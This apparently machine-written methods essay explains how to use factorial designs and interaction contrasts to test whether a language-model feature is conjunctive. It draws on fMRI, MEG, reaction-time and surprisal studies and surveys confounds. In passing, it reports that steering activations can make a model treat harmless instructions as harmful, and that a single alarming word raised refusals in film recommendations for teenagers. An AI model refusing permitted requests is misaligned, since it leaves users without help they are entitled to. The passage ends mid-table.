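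### What averaging does to an interaction

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, or in patches of the cortical surface called vertices. Each contains very many neurons, so the signal is roughly an average. The interaction contrast of an average is the average of the neurons' interaction contrasts, so positive and negative contrasts cancel. If half the neurons in a voxel compute an AND (0, 0, 0, 1) and half compute an OR (0, 1, 1, 1), their average is 0, ½, ½, 1, which is exactly additive. If equal numbers of neurons each respond to a different one of the four combinations, the average is ¼ for every combination, and the voxel seems to respond to nothing.

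Averaging neurons that respond additively can't create an interaction, but converting neural activity into a blood-oxygen signal can, because the conversion isn't linear. For example, neural activity of 1, 2, 2 and 3 across the four conditions has an interaction contrast of 0, but if it produces signals of 1.0, 1.8, 1.8 and 2.3, their contrast is −0.3.

The same can happen when a researcher averages a feature's activation over all the tokens in a message. A negative interaction elsewhere in the sentence could cancel out a conjunctive response at the word "ibuprofen". It is safer to calculate the contrast at matching tokens first and average only if the contrasts agree.

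### Simulating rival codes first

Because a signal can mislead in many ways, Shashidhara, Assem and colleagues (2024) simulated what each hypothesis predicts for their measurements in *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network*. The multiple-demand network is a set of frontal and parietal regions that become more active in many kinds of difficult task. The researchers analysed brain scans of 37 people who did three tasks with pictures of faces or buildings, and tested whether the activity patterns for task and picture type simply added together.

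They simulated a region of 100 vertices under three codes. In the additive code, each vertex had a random value for each task and each picture type, and its activation was the sum of the two relevant values. In the multiplicative code it was their product. In the conjunctive code, each combination had its own random value, which makes it a lookup table. For every code they measured the distance between the patterns for two conditions that differed in task only, in picture type only, or in both. Their index was

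R = distance when both differ / (distance when only task differs + distance when only picture type differs)

The distances are squared, so for an additive code the two single distances add up to the double one and R is 1. In a lookup table all conditions are equally far apart, so R is ½. For a two-by-two design, R also has a simple relation to the interaction share s: R = (1 − s)/(1 + s). This allows a comparison on one scale:

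| Code | R | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative, random values from 0 to 1 | 0.875 | 1/15 |
| Conjunctive (lookup table) | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Lowest value in any brain network | 0.95 | about 1/40 |

The brain data were thus closer to additive than even the multiplicative code was. R was significantly below 1 in most networks, so there was some interaction, but it was no stronger in the multiple-demand network than elsewhere. Shashidhara and colleagues matched the data by simulating a region with about 90% additive and 10% conjunctive vertices. A weak interaction in every vertex could give the same R, and so could a signal that levels off, as they acknowledge. The result is also weak evidence about single neurons, because their interactions may cancel within a vertex.

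Without the simulations, an R of 0.95 would be hard to interpret, and a significance test would only have shown that it differs from 1. The researchers also ran the analysis on the brain's ventricles, which contain fluid and no neurons. They found no differences between conditions there, so the small effects elsewhere were probably not artifacts of the method.

Taylor and Xu looked for interactions with a more sensitive method. Their 13 participants saw eight categories of object, such as cats and chairs, and watched for either an object from the wrong category or an exact repeat. The researchers then used a classifier to identify the task from the difference between two categories' activity patterns. It succeeded in several parietal regions and one region of the ventral visual cortex, so category and task interacted there, though the interaction was much weaker than the separate representations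 of category and task. This is compatible with the near-additive result of Shashidhara and colleagues, because a small interaction can be reliable.

The form of the interaction also differed between regions. The task changed which categories had similar patterns in the parietal regions, but in the ventral regions the similarities stayed the same, as if the task had only shifted or rotated the whole set of patterns. Neither result is evidence of a unit that responds to just one combination.

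Taylor and Xu doubt that the blood-oxygen signal created these interactions, since some regions represented both category and task without a significant interaction. But in two of those regions the interaction was significant in 6 of the 13 participants individually, as many as in the ventral region that passed the group test, which weakens their argument. They also rescaled each activity pattern to a standard spread before the analysis. Like normalisation in a transformer, this step can add a slight interaction to additive patterns. Running simulated additive data through the same steps would show how large that effect is.

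A researcher can do the same for the medication feature before writing all the test messages. Suppose activations within each cell have a standard deviation of 2. With 10 independent messages per cell, the interaction contrast has a standard error of 1.26, so a purely additive feature would produce a contrast of 2 or more in about one experiment in 18. With 50 messages per cell, it would do so in about one in 5,000. The simulation should also include a thresholded sum, which no number of messages can distinguish from a true conjunction unless the experiment also records pre-activations.

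## How has psycholinguistics used interactions, in people and in language models?

Psychologists and linguists can rarely record the neurons that interest them, so they usually infer how the mind combines two things from people's response times or sentence ratings. Their factorial tests therefore measure the output of a whole system, and researchers can run similar tests on a language model's output.

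### Stages and reaction times

Saul Sternberg introduced the additive-factors method in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). In one of his experiments, people saw a series of digits and then decided whether a probe digit had been among them. Both a longer series and a blurred probe slowed their responses. The two delays added together, as *Additive Effects of Item-Specific and Congruency Sequence Effects* recounts, and Sternberg concluded that series length and blurring affect separate stages of processing.

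Suppose that perceiving the probe takes 200 ms when it is clear and 250 ms when it is blurred, and that searching memory takes 100 ms for a short series and 220 ms for a long one. The four reaction times then depend on how the two processes are arranged:

| Arrangement | Clear, short | Blurred, short | Clear, long | Blurred, long | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 300 | 350 | 420 | 470 | 0 |
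| Side by side, until both finish | 200 | 250 | 220 | 250 | −20 |

Successive durations add in milliseconds, so the hypothesis itself determines the scale, and the problem of removable interactions hardly arises.

Researchers also inferred shared stages from interactions. According to *Reading Aloud*, if two factors interact, a theorist who assumes discrete stages can infer that they affect at least one common stage. The second row of the table is a counterexample if the stages can overlap. Each factor affects only its own process, but the effects don't add because the faster process has to wait for the slower one. More generally, according to *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) facilitates overall visual search response times*, factors that affect two parallel processes must interact. An interaction in reaction times is therefore weak evidence that anything combines the two factors.

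The inference from additivity to stages is disputed too. Cascade models have no discrete stages, because each process passes on partial results as soon as it has any, but some versions still produce additive mean times. In 2011 two critics used simulations of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word, to argue that even a single process could produce additive times. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replied that the simulated effects were not additive. The extra time for a mismatched word ranged from 1.00 to 1.77 units across levels of ink saturation, whereas additivity requires it to be constant.

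Sternberg accepts that additivity is evidence for separate stages but does not prove them. However, every alternative model shown to produce additivity does so because the factors separately affect distinct processes. Additivity is therefore better evidence that two processes are distinct than that one finishes before the other begins.

### The cost of an island

In "What do you think that John bought?", "what" stands for the thing bought, so there is a gap after "bought" where the object would normally be. The gap can be very far from the question word. But most English speakers reject "What do you wonder whether John bought?" Linguists use the term "islands" for structures like this "whether" clause, because a question word outside them can't be linked to a gap inside them.

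The sentence might also sound bad for more ordinary reasons. Long dependencies are harder to process than short ones, and "whether" clauses are more complex than "that" clauses. Sprouse, Caponigro and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental syntax and the variation of island effects in English and Italian*, separate these costs with four sentence types. The ratings here are invented, on a scale from 1 to 7:

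| | Short dependency | Long dependency |
|---|---|---|
| No island | Who thinks that John bought a car? (6.0) | What do you think that John bought? (5.2) |
| Island | Who wonders whether John bought a car? (5.5) | What do you wonder whether John bought? (2.5) |

The long dependency lowers the rating by 0.8 points and the island structure lowers it by 0.5, so if the two effects simply added, the last sentence would get 4.7. It gets 2.5, and the missing 2.2 points are the island effect. Sprouse and colleagues measure this effect with a difference-in-differences score, (6.0 − 5.5) − (5.2 − 2.5) = −2.2. This is the interaction contrast, and it is negative because the island effect lowers the rating. A linguist who compared only the best and worst sentences would attribute the whole 3.5-point drop to the island constraint, although 1.3 points of it come from the separate effects of the long dependency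 and the island structure.

The argument for a separate constraint is that both factors also occur in acceptable sentences. If neither lowers the rating much alone, something about their combination must explain the rest of the drop. This assumes that equal steps on the rating scale represent equal differences in acceptability. The assumption matters because each factor lowers the rating at both levels of the other, so rescaling the ratings without changing their order could remove the interaction.

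Sprouse and colleagues ran eight main experiments, covering four types of island in English and Italian, in questions and in relative clauses. Island effects varied between questions and relative clauses, but not quite in the pattern linguists had reported.

However, a superadditive cost might come from processing. Hofmeister and Sag argue in *Cognitive Constraints and Island Effects* that island effects are graded, and that changes which leave the island intact can radically alter people's judgments. In one version of the processing account, difficulties add up, and the cost appears only when their total exceeds a limit. Suppose that a long dependency and a "whether" clause each add 2 units of load, and that a reader can handle 3. The overload is then 1 in the sentence with both and 0 in the other three. This is a thresholded sum, like the ReLU neuron with an additive pre-activation, and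 it produces a perfect conjunctive pattern without any rule about islands.

If this account is right, a reader who can handle 4 units should have no island effect, so the effect should depend on a person's capacity. Sprouse, Wagers and Phillips (2012), in *A test of the relation between working memory capacity and syntactic island effects*, tested more than 300 English speakers on four island types. Their two studies used two sentence-rating tasks and two memory tests: serial recall, in which people repeat a list in order, and the n-back task, in which they watch for an item that matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. They found no evidence that memory capacity was related to the size of the island effects.

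Hofmeister, Staum Casasanto and Sag (2012) replied in *How do individual cognitive differences relate to acceptability judgments?*, questioning both the reliance on a null result and the memory tests. If serial recall doesn't measure the capacity that limits sentence processing, its failure to predict island effects is little evidence against the processing account. The four ratings can't settle this dispute, because a grammatical constraint and a processing overload predict the same pattern. Settling it requires another variable that affects only one of the two.

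### "Red boat" and "cup, boat"

To understand "red boat", a reader has to read two words instead of one and also combine them. In *Simple Composition*, Bemis and Pylkkänen (2011) designed an experiment to separate the effect of combining words from the effect of reading an extra word. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, and analysed only the response to the second word, such as "boat".

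In the composition task, people read "red boat" or "xkq boat" and then judged whether a coloured shape matched everything they had read. In the list task, they read "cup, boat" or "xkq boat" and judged whether the shape matched any of the words. Reading two real words should have a similar effect in both tasks, but only "red boat" requires people to combine the words. Because the design crosses the number of words with the task, activity related to combination should appear as an interaction between the two.

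Bemis and Pylkkänen analysed 20 participants and found such interactions in three brain regions. The means are estimates of activity in nanoampere metres:

| Region and time after the second word | List: "xkq boat" | List: "cup, boat" | Composition: "xkq boat" | Composition: "red boat" | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left anterior temporal, 184–255 ms | 3.31 | 3.29 | 2.85 | 3.87 | 1.04 |
| Ventromedial prefrontal, 331–480 ms | 3.02 | 2.69 | 2.74 | 3.61 | 1.20 |
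| Right anterior temporal, 184–246 ms | 3.57 | 3.73 | 2.83 | 3.86 | 0.87 |

They found no significant interaction in two traditional language areas, the left inferior frontal gyrus (which includes Broca's area) and the left posterior temporal lobe. Effort probably doesn't explain the extra activity for "red boat", because people responded faster after it (609 ms on average) than in any other condition.

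A significant interaction isn't always evidence that a region combines the words, as the right temporal region shows. The interaction there had a lower p-value than the one in the left region (0.008 against 0.039), but "red boat" produced hardly more activity than "cup, boat". The interaction came mainly from unusually low activity for "xkq boat" in the composition task. Bemis and Pylkkänen concluded that the task had probably suppressed activity in that condition.

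Their statistical test could not exclude such a case by itself. A difference between "red boat" and "xkq boat" in the composition task counted towards a positive result, and any difference between the two list conditions counted against it, but the test never compared the two "xkq boat" conditions with each other. Even in the left temporal region, the gap between those conditions (3.31 − 2.85 = 0.46) makes up almost half of the interaction contrast. Because people did the tasks in separate blocks, it's hard to know which of the two is the better baseline.

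*Flexible Composition* (Bemis and Pylkkänen, 2013) compared "red cup" with "cup red". When people checked the words against a separate colour blob and shape outline, only "red cup" produced combinatorial activity in the left anterior temporal lobe. When the blob and outline were replaced by a single coloured shape, "cup red" did too. The response therefore depended on what people had to do with the words, not just on their grammar.

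*Minimal phrase composition revealed by intracranial recordings* (2022) used electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients as they listened to phrases and to pairs containing a made-up word, such as "red fulg". It found activity specific to phrases in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, further back than the region identified in the earlier MEG work. The results might disagree because MEG estimates locations from outside the head, or because these patients were listening rather than reading.

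### Why adding surprisals means multiplying probabilities

A standard transformer puts every token through the same layers, so it has no useful equivalent of a reaction time. Researchers instead measure surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. In base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, cite repeated findings that people's reading times rise linearly with surprisal. Effects that add in surprisal should therefore also add in reading time, which is a good reason to test for interactions on the surprisal scale.

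In probabilities, however, such effects multiply. Suppose that a word has a probability of 1/2, that factor A divides it by 4, and that factor B divides it by 8:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 0.33 |
| Surprisal in bits | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The interaction contrast of surprisal is zero exactly when p₁₁ · p₀₀ = p₁₀ · p₀₁. If the contrast is 1 bit, the word's probability with both factors present is half what this equation predicts.

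The same property lets researchers measure the surprisal of a whole phrase. The probability of a phrase is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on, so the surprisals of the words add up to the surprisal of the phrase.

### Does a language model link "what" to a gap?

In 2018 Ethan Wilcox, Roger Levy, Takashi Morita and Richard Futrell used a factorial design to test whether recurrent networks, an older type of language model, had learned the link between question words and gaps. The design crosses "that" or "what" (the filler) with the presence or absence of a gap. In this invented example, the numbers are the surprisal of "on the shelf" in bits, and an asterisk marks an ungrammatical sentence:

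| | No gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| "that" | I know that the nurse placed the tablets on the shelf. (10) | *I know that the nurse placed on the shelf. (18) |
| "what" | *I know what the nurse placed the tablets on the shelf. (13) | I know what the nurse placed on the shelf. (11) |

The interaction contrast is 11 − 13 − 18 + 10 = −10 bits. The gap raises surprisal by 8 bits after "that" and lowers it by 2 bits after "what", so the interaction is a crossover that no change of scale can remove. It also differs from an AND, because the sentences are grammatical when they have both a filler and a gap or neither.

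Wilcox and colleagues found this interaction with gaps in several positions and over long stretches of text. They also placed gaps inside islands, where "what" should no longer make a gap acceptable. The interaction weakened for some types of island but not all.

A model can pass the basic test without having learned the grammar. Suppose the surprisals were 10 and 18 bits after "that", and 11 and 16 bits after "what". The contrast would still be −3 bits, even though the ungrammatical continuation after "what" would have a lower surprisal (11) than the grammatical one (16). Researchers should therefore compare the two "what" sentences directly as well as calculating the interaction.

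A network could show the right preferences by following a cruder rule, such as "after 'what', expect a missing object somewhere". This rule would make a gap less surprising even in "I know what surprised the nurse who placed on the shelf", where "what" is already the subject of "surprised" and can't fill the gap. A weaker interaction inside an island might also mean only that the network retains less information about "what" in complicated sentences. To test for this, a control sentence should be as long and complicated as the island sentence but allow the gap.

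### Agreement errors in four languages

People sometimes accept "The key to the cabinets are rusty", although the verb should agree with "key". They accept "are" less often when "cabinets" is replaced with "cabinet". Psycholinguists call the intervening noun an attractor and the error agreement attraction. Measured in surprisal, attraction is itself an interaction, because a plural attractor should make the ungrammatical "are" less surprising without doing the same for the correct "is".

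Turk and Neu asked whether this interaction depends on a third factor, syncretism, in which one word form serves several grammatical functions. English "gardens" can be a subject or an object, but "elves'" can only be a possessive. On one theory, a reader who comes across an unexpected plural verb searches memory for a plural subject and is more likely to retrieve a noun whose form could be a plural subject. In experiments with people, syncretism strengthened attraction in English, German and Russian but not in Turkish.

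Turk and Neu measured surprisal in a GPT-2-style model for each language. Their regression included all three factors and treated the items as a random sample. The second and third columns show how much a plural attractor changed the surprisal of an ungrammatical verb:

| Language | Syncretic form | Non-syncretic form | Three-way coefficient | Probability that it is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
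| English | −2.01 | −0.54 | 1.13 | > 0.999 |
| Russian | −0.54 | −0.04 | 0.57 | > 0.999 |
| German | −0.60 | −0.66 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Turkish | −0.59 | −0.69 | −0.31 | 0.33 |

A positive coefficient means that attraction is weaker with the non-syncretic form. English and Russian match the human results on this point. Turk and Neu also count German as a replication in their abstract, but the raw difference is close to zero and slightly in the wrong direction, and the coefficient has about an 18% chance of being negative. The Turkish result agrees with the human null result, but this is weak support because the standard errors of the two Turkish effects (1.23 and 0.85) were larger than the effects. The experiment could easily have missed an influence of syncretism.

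The English result is the clearest, but it may not be due to syncretism alone. In "The statue in the elf's gardens are", the syncretic noun is right next to the verb, while the possessive is further away. A model that gave more weight to nearby nouns could produce the same three-way interaction.

Russian also has singular forms that look like plural subjects, such as *večerinki*, which can mean "of the party" or "parties". People made more agreement errors after such singulars than after true plurals that don't look like subjects. The Russian model did not reproduce this reversal.

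### From the output to a component

All these surprisal tests measure the whole model's output. A nonzero contrast may come from one neuron, from many components together, or from the softmax, which can turn additive logits into an interaction in surprisal. A contrast of zero doesn't rule out a conjunctive feature, because the model may not use that feature to predict the word, or another component may cancel its effect.

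Turk and Neu also measured attention entropy, which is how evenly a model spreads its attention over the candidate nouns when it processes the verb. In English, a plural attractor increased the entropy by 0.095 with syncretic forms and by 0.002 with non-syncretic forms. In the other languages, syncretism had no clear effect on the entropy. They averaged the attention over all the heads in one layer, so the measurement could not identify a component. They also took it from BERT-style models, whereas the surprisals came from GPT-2-style ones, so even a clear result could not have explained the interaction in surprisal.

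Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, combined a behavioural test with an intervention. Repeating "France" in "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or France" seems redundant, but it makes sense if an earlier sentence explains that she will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. People completed the sentence with the repeated word 72% of the time after such an explanation, and 28% of the time after a plain list. Most of the 12 language models tested, especially the larger ones, also repeated the word after the explanation and avoided it after the list.

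The researchers then varied the earlier sentence in a 2 × 2 × 2 design. Each pair of countries could be in the same order as in the final sentence or reversed, and the two pairs could be swapped. In the larger models, matching all three orders helped more than any single match. This could reflect either a three-way conjunction or three additive benefits. The regression could not distinguish the two because it compared complete matches with all other arrangements.

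For the intervention, Boguraev and colleagues copied the model's activations from one mention of "France" to another, ambiguous mention. The model then became more likely to continue with whichever subject, physics or mathematics, was to be studied in the part of the sentence they copied from. The activations at "France" carried information about both the country and its context. But they copied whole activation vectors, and a vector that is the sum of a "France" direction and a "mathematics" direction would have the same effect as one with a conjunctive feature for the pair.

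## Which confounds can imitate a conjunction?

In the experiment on repeated country names, the control sentence was a plain list. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that this list lacks both the pairs joined by "or" and the separate subjects of study, although the theory they were testing treats the two as inseparable. A confound is an unwanted difference that accompanies the intended one, so that either could explain the result. Factorial designs remove many confounds automatically, but those that remain can make a feature look conjunctive when it only adds its inputs or responds to something else.

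### Why most differences cancel

Suppose that the response in each cell is the sum of r, which the researcher wants to measure, and c, the effect of a confound. Then

IC(r + c) = IC(r) + IC(c)

If c depends only on the topic, it has some value t in both medication cells and 0 in the other two, so IC(c) = t − t − 0 + 0 = 0. A confound that depends only on the asker also cancels, as does the sum of a topic confound and an asker confound. But if c is k in the "both" cell and 0 elsewhere, IC(c) = k, and the confound alone produces a perfect conjunctive pattern.

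Take sentence length, and suppose that each token raises a feature's activation by 0.05:

| | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Effect on activation | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Tokens, with an extra clause in "both" | 10 | 12 | 13 | 21 | 6 |
| Effect on activation | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.30 |

The drug name adds two tokens and the child's introduction adds three, and neither affects the contrast. The extra clause, such as "and my mum is at work", does affect it. A writer (human or language model) adds this clause because a child's question about tablets seems to need an explanation.

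The cancellation protects the interaction contrast but not the single-factor means, so a length effect can still push those means away from the baseline and hide a real conjunctive pattern. It also requires the confound's effects to add. If activation rose with the square of the length, the first row would become 100, 144, 169 and 225, with a contrast of 12. Matching the lengths is therefore still worthwhile.

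Linguists ran into these limits when they tested language models on sentences with two gaps, such as "I know who John's talking to is about to annoy soon". The tests compare the surprisal of a word that implies a gap, like "soon", with the surprisal of a noun that fills it. *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025) found that the two differed by about 11.5 bits on average across 8,064 items. The interaction contrast removes that difference only if it is the same after "who" and after "that". Replacing "who" with "that" also means filling the first gap ("John's talking to Mary"), so one factor changes two things. *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025) describes new items, built from strict templates, for comparing single words at the second gap.

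### What only the "both" cell contains

A child's question about medication can be dangerous, unexpected, phrased in a stock way and likely to get a particular kind of reply. Any of these properties could activate the feature.

The danger explanation, that the feature responds to a child at risk, calls for a third factor. The researcher crosses topic and asker with whether the question is risky for a child. A danger feature might then have these means:

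| Questions about the other topic and about medication | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a magnet works; how many tablets to take | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| How to light the stove; how many tablets to take | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Who discovered gravity; who discovered aspirin | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first row is identical to that of the conjunctive medication feature because only the medication question is risky. The interaction disappears when the topics are equally risky or equally harmless. A conjunctive feature would have a contrast of about 3.6 in all three rows.

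A single alarming word can change a model's behaviour considerably. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) asked six models to recommend films and series to a teenager, and replaced an adjective such as "popular" with "explicit" or "naughty". In five models the share of unsuitable recommendations fell by 14.7 to 57.3 percentage points, largely because the models refused more often. In the sixth it rose by almost 60 points. But the user was a teenager in every version, so the experiment covers only two of the four cells and can't show whether the word has more effect for teenagers than for adults.

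Surprise can imitate a conjunction because it has its own interaction contrast, which the researcher can measure. Suppose that "ibuprofen" has a surprisal of 9 bits in an adult's message and 12 in a child's, while "magnet" has 9 in the adult's and 7 in the child's. The contrast is 12 − 9 − 7 + 9 = 5 bits, so a feature that responds to surprising words would be superadditive. To control for this, the researcher can test another unlikely pair, such as a nine-year-old asking about mortgages. If "mortgage" is just as surprising there and the feature stays inactive, surprise doesn't explain the feature's response to "ibuprofen" in the child's message.

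A feature that seems to compute a conjunction may simply detect a stock phrase such as "children's ibuprofen". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, and counting small effects. For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but avoided its usual wording. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature, but the test was strict. The language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so a feature that usually tracked reasoning could still fail. Researchers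 can apply the same two checks to the medication feature by inserting "children's" and "ibuprofen" into an unrelated text, and by rewording the child's question as "I'm in primary school. What does the pink fever syrup do?"

The likely reply is harder to control, because models answer children differently. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, gave 13 models the same 500 questions with no sign of the asker's age, with a hint that a child was asking, and with an instruction stating an age of 7 to 11. A judge model scored how suitable the replies were for children, from 1 to 5. The hint raised the average score by 0.89 points and the stated age raised it by 1.67. A feature could therefore be active in the "both" cell because the model is about to write "ask a grown-up". Other messages that lead to this reply, such as a child asking whether to meet a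 friend from an online game, can test for that. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) similarly includes a task that controls for the answer the model has to predict, because different constructions could otherwise seem to share a mechanism only because they lead to similar answers.

Reading the activation earlier also helps, because a feature that becomes active only after the end of the message is more likely to concern the reply. *Many Are My Names* (2026) cites evidence that in Google's Gemma models, activations at the newline just before the reply predict the emotion the model will express. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that activations at the last token of the user's instruction carry information about harmfulness, while those at the last token before the reply carry information about refusal. It also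 reports that pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model judges the instructions harmful.

### "A and B occur" and "A belongs to B"

"A child asks about medication" and "a doctor asks about medication for a child" both mention a child and medication, but the child is asking only in the first. A feature that responds to both detects that the two concepts are present, not how they are related.

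Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, give this distinction a precise form for images. A scene's feature code F lists which properties occur in it, and its object code O lists which combinations occur. A red square with a blue circle has the same feature code as a red circle with a blue square, but a different object code. For a network's representation Z, the information about binding beyond the information about presence is

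I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

where I(O; Z) is how many bits Z reveals about O. In the basic two-by-two design this quantity is always zero. Anyone who knows whether a child and medication occur in a message also knows which of the four cells it comes from, so there is nothing left to learn about who is asking. To test binding, the design needs messages with the same concepts in different roles.

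Messages that contain the same concepts in different combinations also test additivity. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) considers representations in which a scene is a sum of objects and each object is a sum of concepts. If the sum were perfect, a red square with a blue circle would have the same representation as a red circle with a blue square. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, recognises the individual concepts reliably but often fails to match the right combinations.

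For the medication feature, swapping the roles separates three possibilities:

| Message | Child and medication occur | Child asks | Child takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm nine and my head hurts. How much ibuprofen can I take? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I'm nine and my dad's head hurts. How much ibuprofen can he take? | Yes | Yes | No |
| I'm a dad and my nine-year-old's head hurts. How much ibuprofen can she take? | Yes | No | Yes |

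Swapping roles usually changes the word order too, which can affect the activations more than the roles do. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with a role-swapped version ("The author saved the lawyer") and a passive with the original roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer"). In four older models, the activations for the original were more similar to those for the role-swapped sentence than to those for the passive, whereas people judged the passive more similar. Some attention heads in one of the models did track the roles across constructions. The researcher should therefore test each role in several constructions, so that the child doesn't always come first in sentences where the child asks.

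### Tokens, positions and negation

Some features respond to pieces of words. Ronge and colleagues describe a Llama 3.1 feature labeled "references to coffee" that also fires on "coffin", because both words contain the token "coff". A medication feature might similarly respond to a fragment that several drug names share, so the items should use drugs with unrelated names.

Splitting also complicates the choice of where to read the activation. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses the first token of each word and warns that averaging over the tokens may dilute the signal. For drug names the last token is safer, because "ib" alone doesn't identify the word as "ibuprofen". Choosing words with equal numbers of tokens avoids misalignment but leaves fewer items. When Misra and colleagues needed exact alignment to copy activations between prompts, they could keep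 only 51 of their 75 pairs.

In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at a token can reflect both properties only once both have appeared. In "I'm nine. How does ibuprofen work?" this can first happen at the end of the drug name. At "nine", even a perfect conjunctive feature would have a contrast of zero. All four versions should give the properties in the same order, at the same distance from the token where the researcher reads the activation.

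Many studies instead summarise a whole message in one number. Ma and colleagues take each feature's maximum over tokens, which makes the result less sensitive to the length of the text. *Latent Terms* (2026) prefers the sum for document search, because the maximum discards repeated weaker activations. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content and the maximum for social and governance content. For a test of conjunction, however, the maximum has a serious drawback. Suppose that a feature adds 2 for medication and 2 for a child at the topic word ("ibuprofen" or "magnet"), and that the word "How" always activates it at 2:

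| Reading | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the topic word | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum over tokens | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Maximum over tokens | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Taking the maximum across tokens makes an additive feature look perfectly conjunctive, because the maximum can't fall below the feature's irrelevant response to "How". It can also make a sum look like an OR. If the feature responds at 2 to "nine" and separately at 2 to "ibuprofen", but not to "How", the maximum is 0 when neither word is present and 2 when either or both are.

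Negation is a poor way to remove a property, because "I'm not a child" still mentions a child. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied the related case of instructions not to mention a concept. They trained probes to score, from 0 to 1, the presence of a concept in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Forbidding a concept gave higher scores than leaving it out of the prompt. The size of the difference depended on which tokens were measured. It was at most 0.28 at the last token, 0.63 averaged over all tokens and 0.81 at the tokens associated with the concept.

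In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary negation with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They found that the two models they examined in detail build a new representation of "not an amphibian" and, to a lesser extent, suppress "amphibian". Negation can also activate features of its own. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) describes one feature that fires on words like "not" and another that fires on tokens in negated contexts.

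Extra signals such as negation don't always cancel. Suppose each missing property is expressed with a negation, such as "I'm not a child". Only the "both" version then contains no negation, so a component that is active unless the message contains a negation would be active only in that cell and would look like a perfect conjunction. It is therefore better to express the missing property without a negation, as in "I'm fifty".

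### One item in six versions

The item below has the four basic versions and two controls. The last four columns show how active four kinds of feature should be. The presence feature responds whenever a child and medication both occur, regardless of who is asking.

| Version | Message | Conjunctive | Additive | Presence | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | I'm nine and writing a quiz for a friend. How does aspirin work? | High | High | High | Low |
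| Medication only | I'm fifty and writing a quiz for a friend. How does aspirin work? | Low | Half | Low | Low |
| Child only | I'm nine and writing a quiz for a friend. How does gravity work? | Low | Half | Low | Low |
| Neither | I'm fifty and writing a quiz for a friend. How does gravity work? | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Role control | I'm fifty and writing a quiz for a child. How does aspirin work? | Low | Half | High | Low |
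| Danger control | I'm nine and home alone with a friend. How does the stove work? | Low | Half | Low | High |

- **Length:** Every version has 13 words. The researcher still has to check that "nine" and "fifty", and "aspirin" and "gravity", have equal numbers of tokens in the model under test.
- **Order:** The age always comes first, so the topic word is the earliest place where a conjunctive response can appear.
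- **Reading position:** The researcher reads the activation at the last piece of the topic word and again at "work", which is the same in every version and comes before the markers that introduce the reply.
- **Purpose:** The quiz gives both askers a harmless reason to ask about aspirin. If the feature is inactive on the "both" version but active on children's questions about doses, the danger explanation becomes more likely.
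- **Reply:** The danger control also tests for the likely reply, because a model may well tell a child alone with a stove to find an adult.
- **Wording:** No version contains a stock phrase or a negation. A second item should replace "nine" with "in primary school" and "aspirin" with "insulin", so that the result doesn't depend on two particular words.

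## Can other models write the test sentences?

Testing a feature takes hundreds of items, though two are enough to illustrate a design. Suppose a researcher wants to show that medication alone raises the activation by less than 0.5, and the true rise for the conjunctive medication feature is 0.2. If activations have a standard deviation of 2 within each cell, 50 independent messages per cell give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 ± 0.8, which extends well above 0.5. With 400 per cell, the interval is 0.2 ± 0.28, which stays just below 0.5. Matched items need fewer, but they still have to vary the drug, the age and the situation. Few people would write 1,600 messages by hand to fill four cells, so researchers increasingly use a generator model, a language model that writes the stimuli for testing another model.

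### Templates, natural text and generated text

| Source | Control | Variety | Naturalness |
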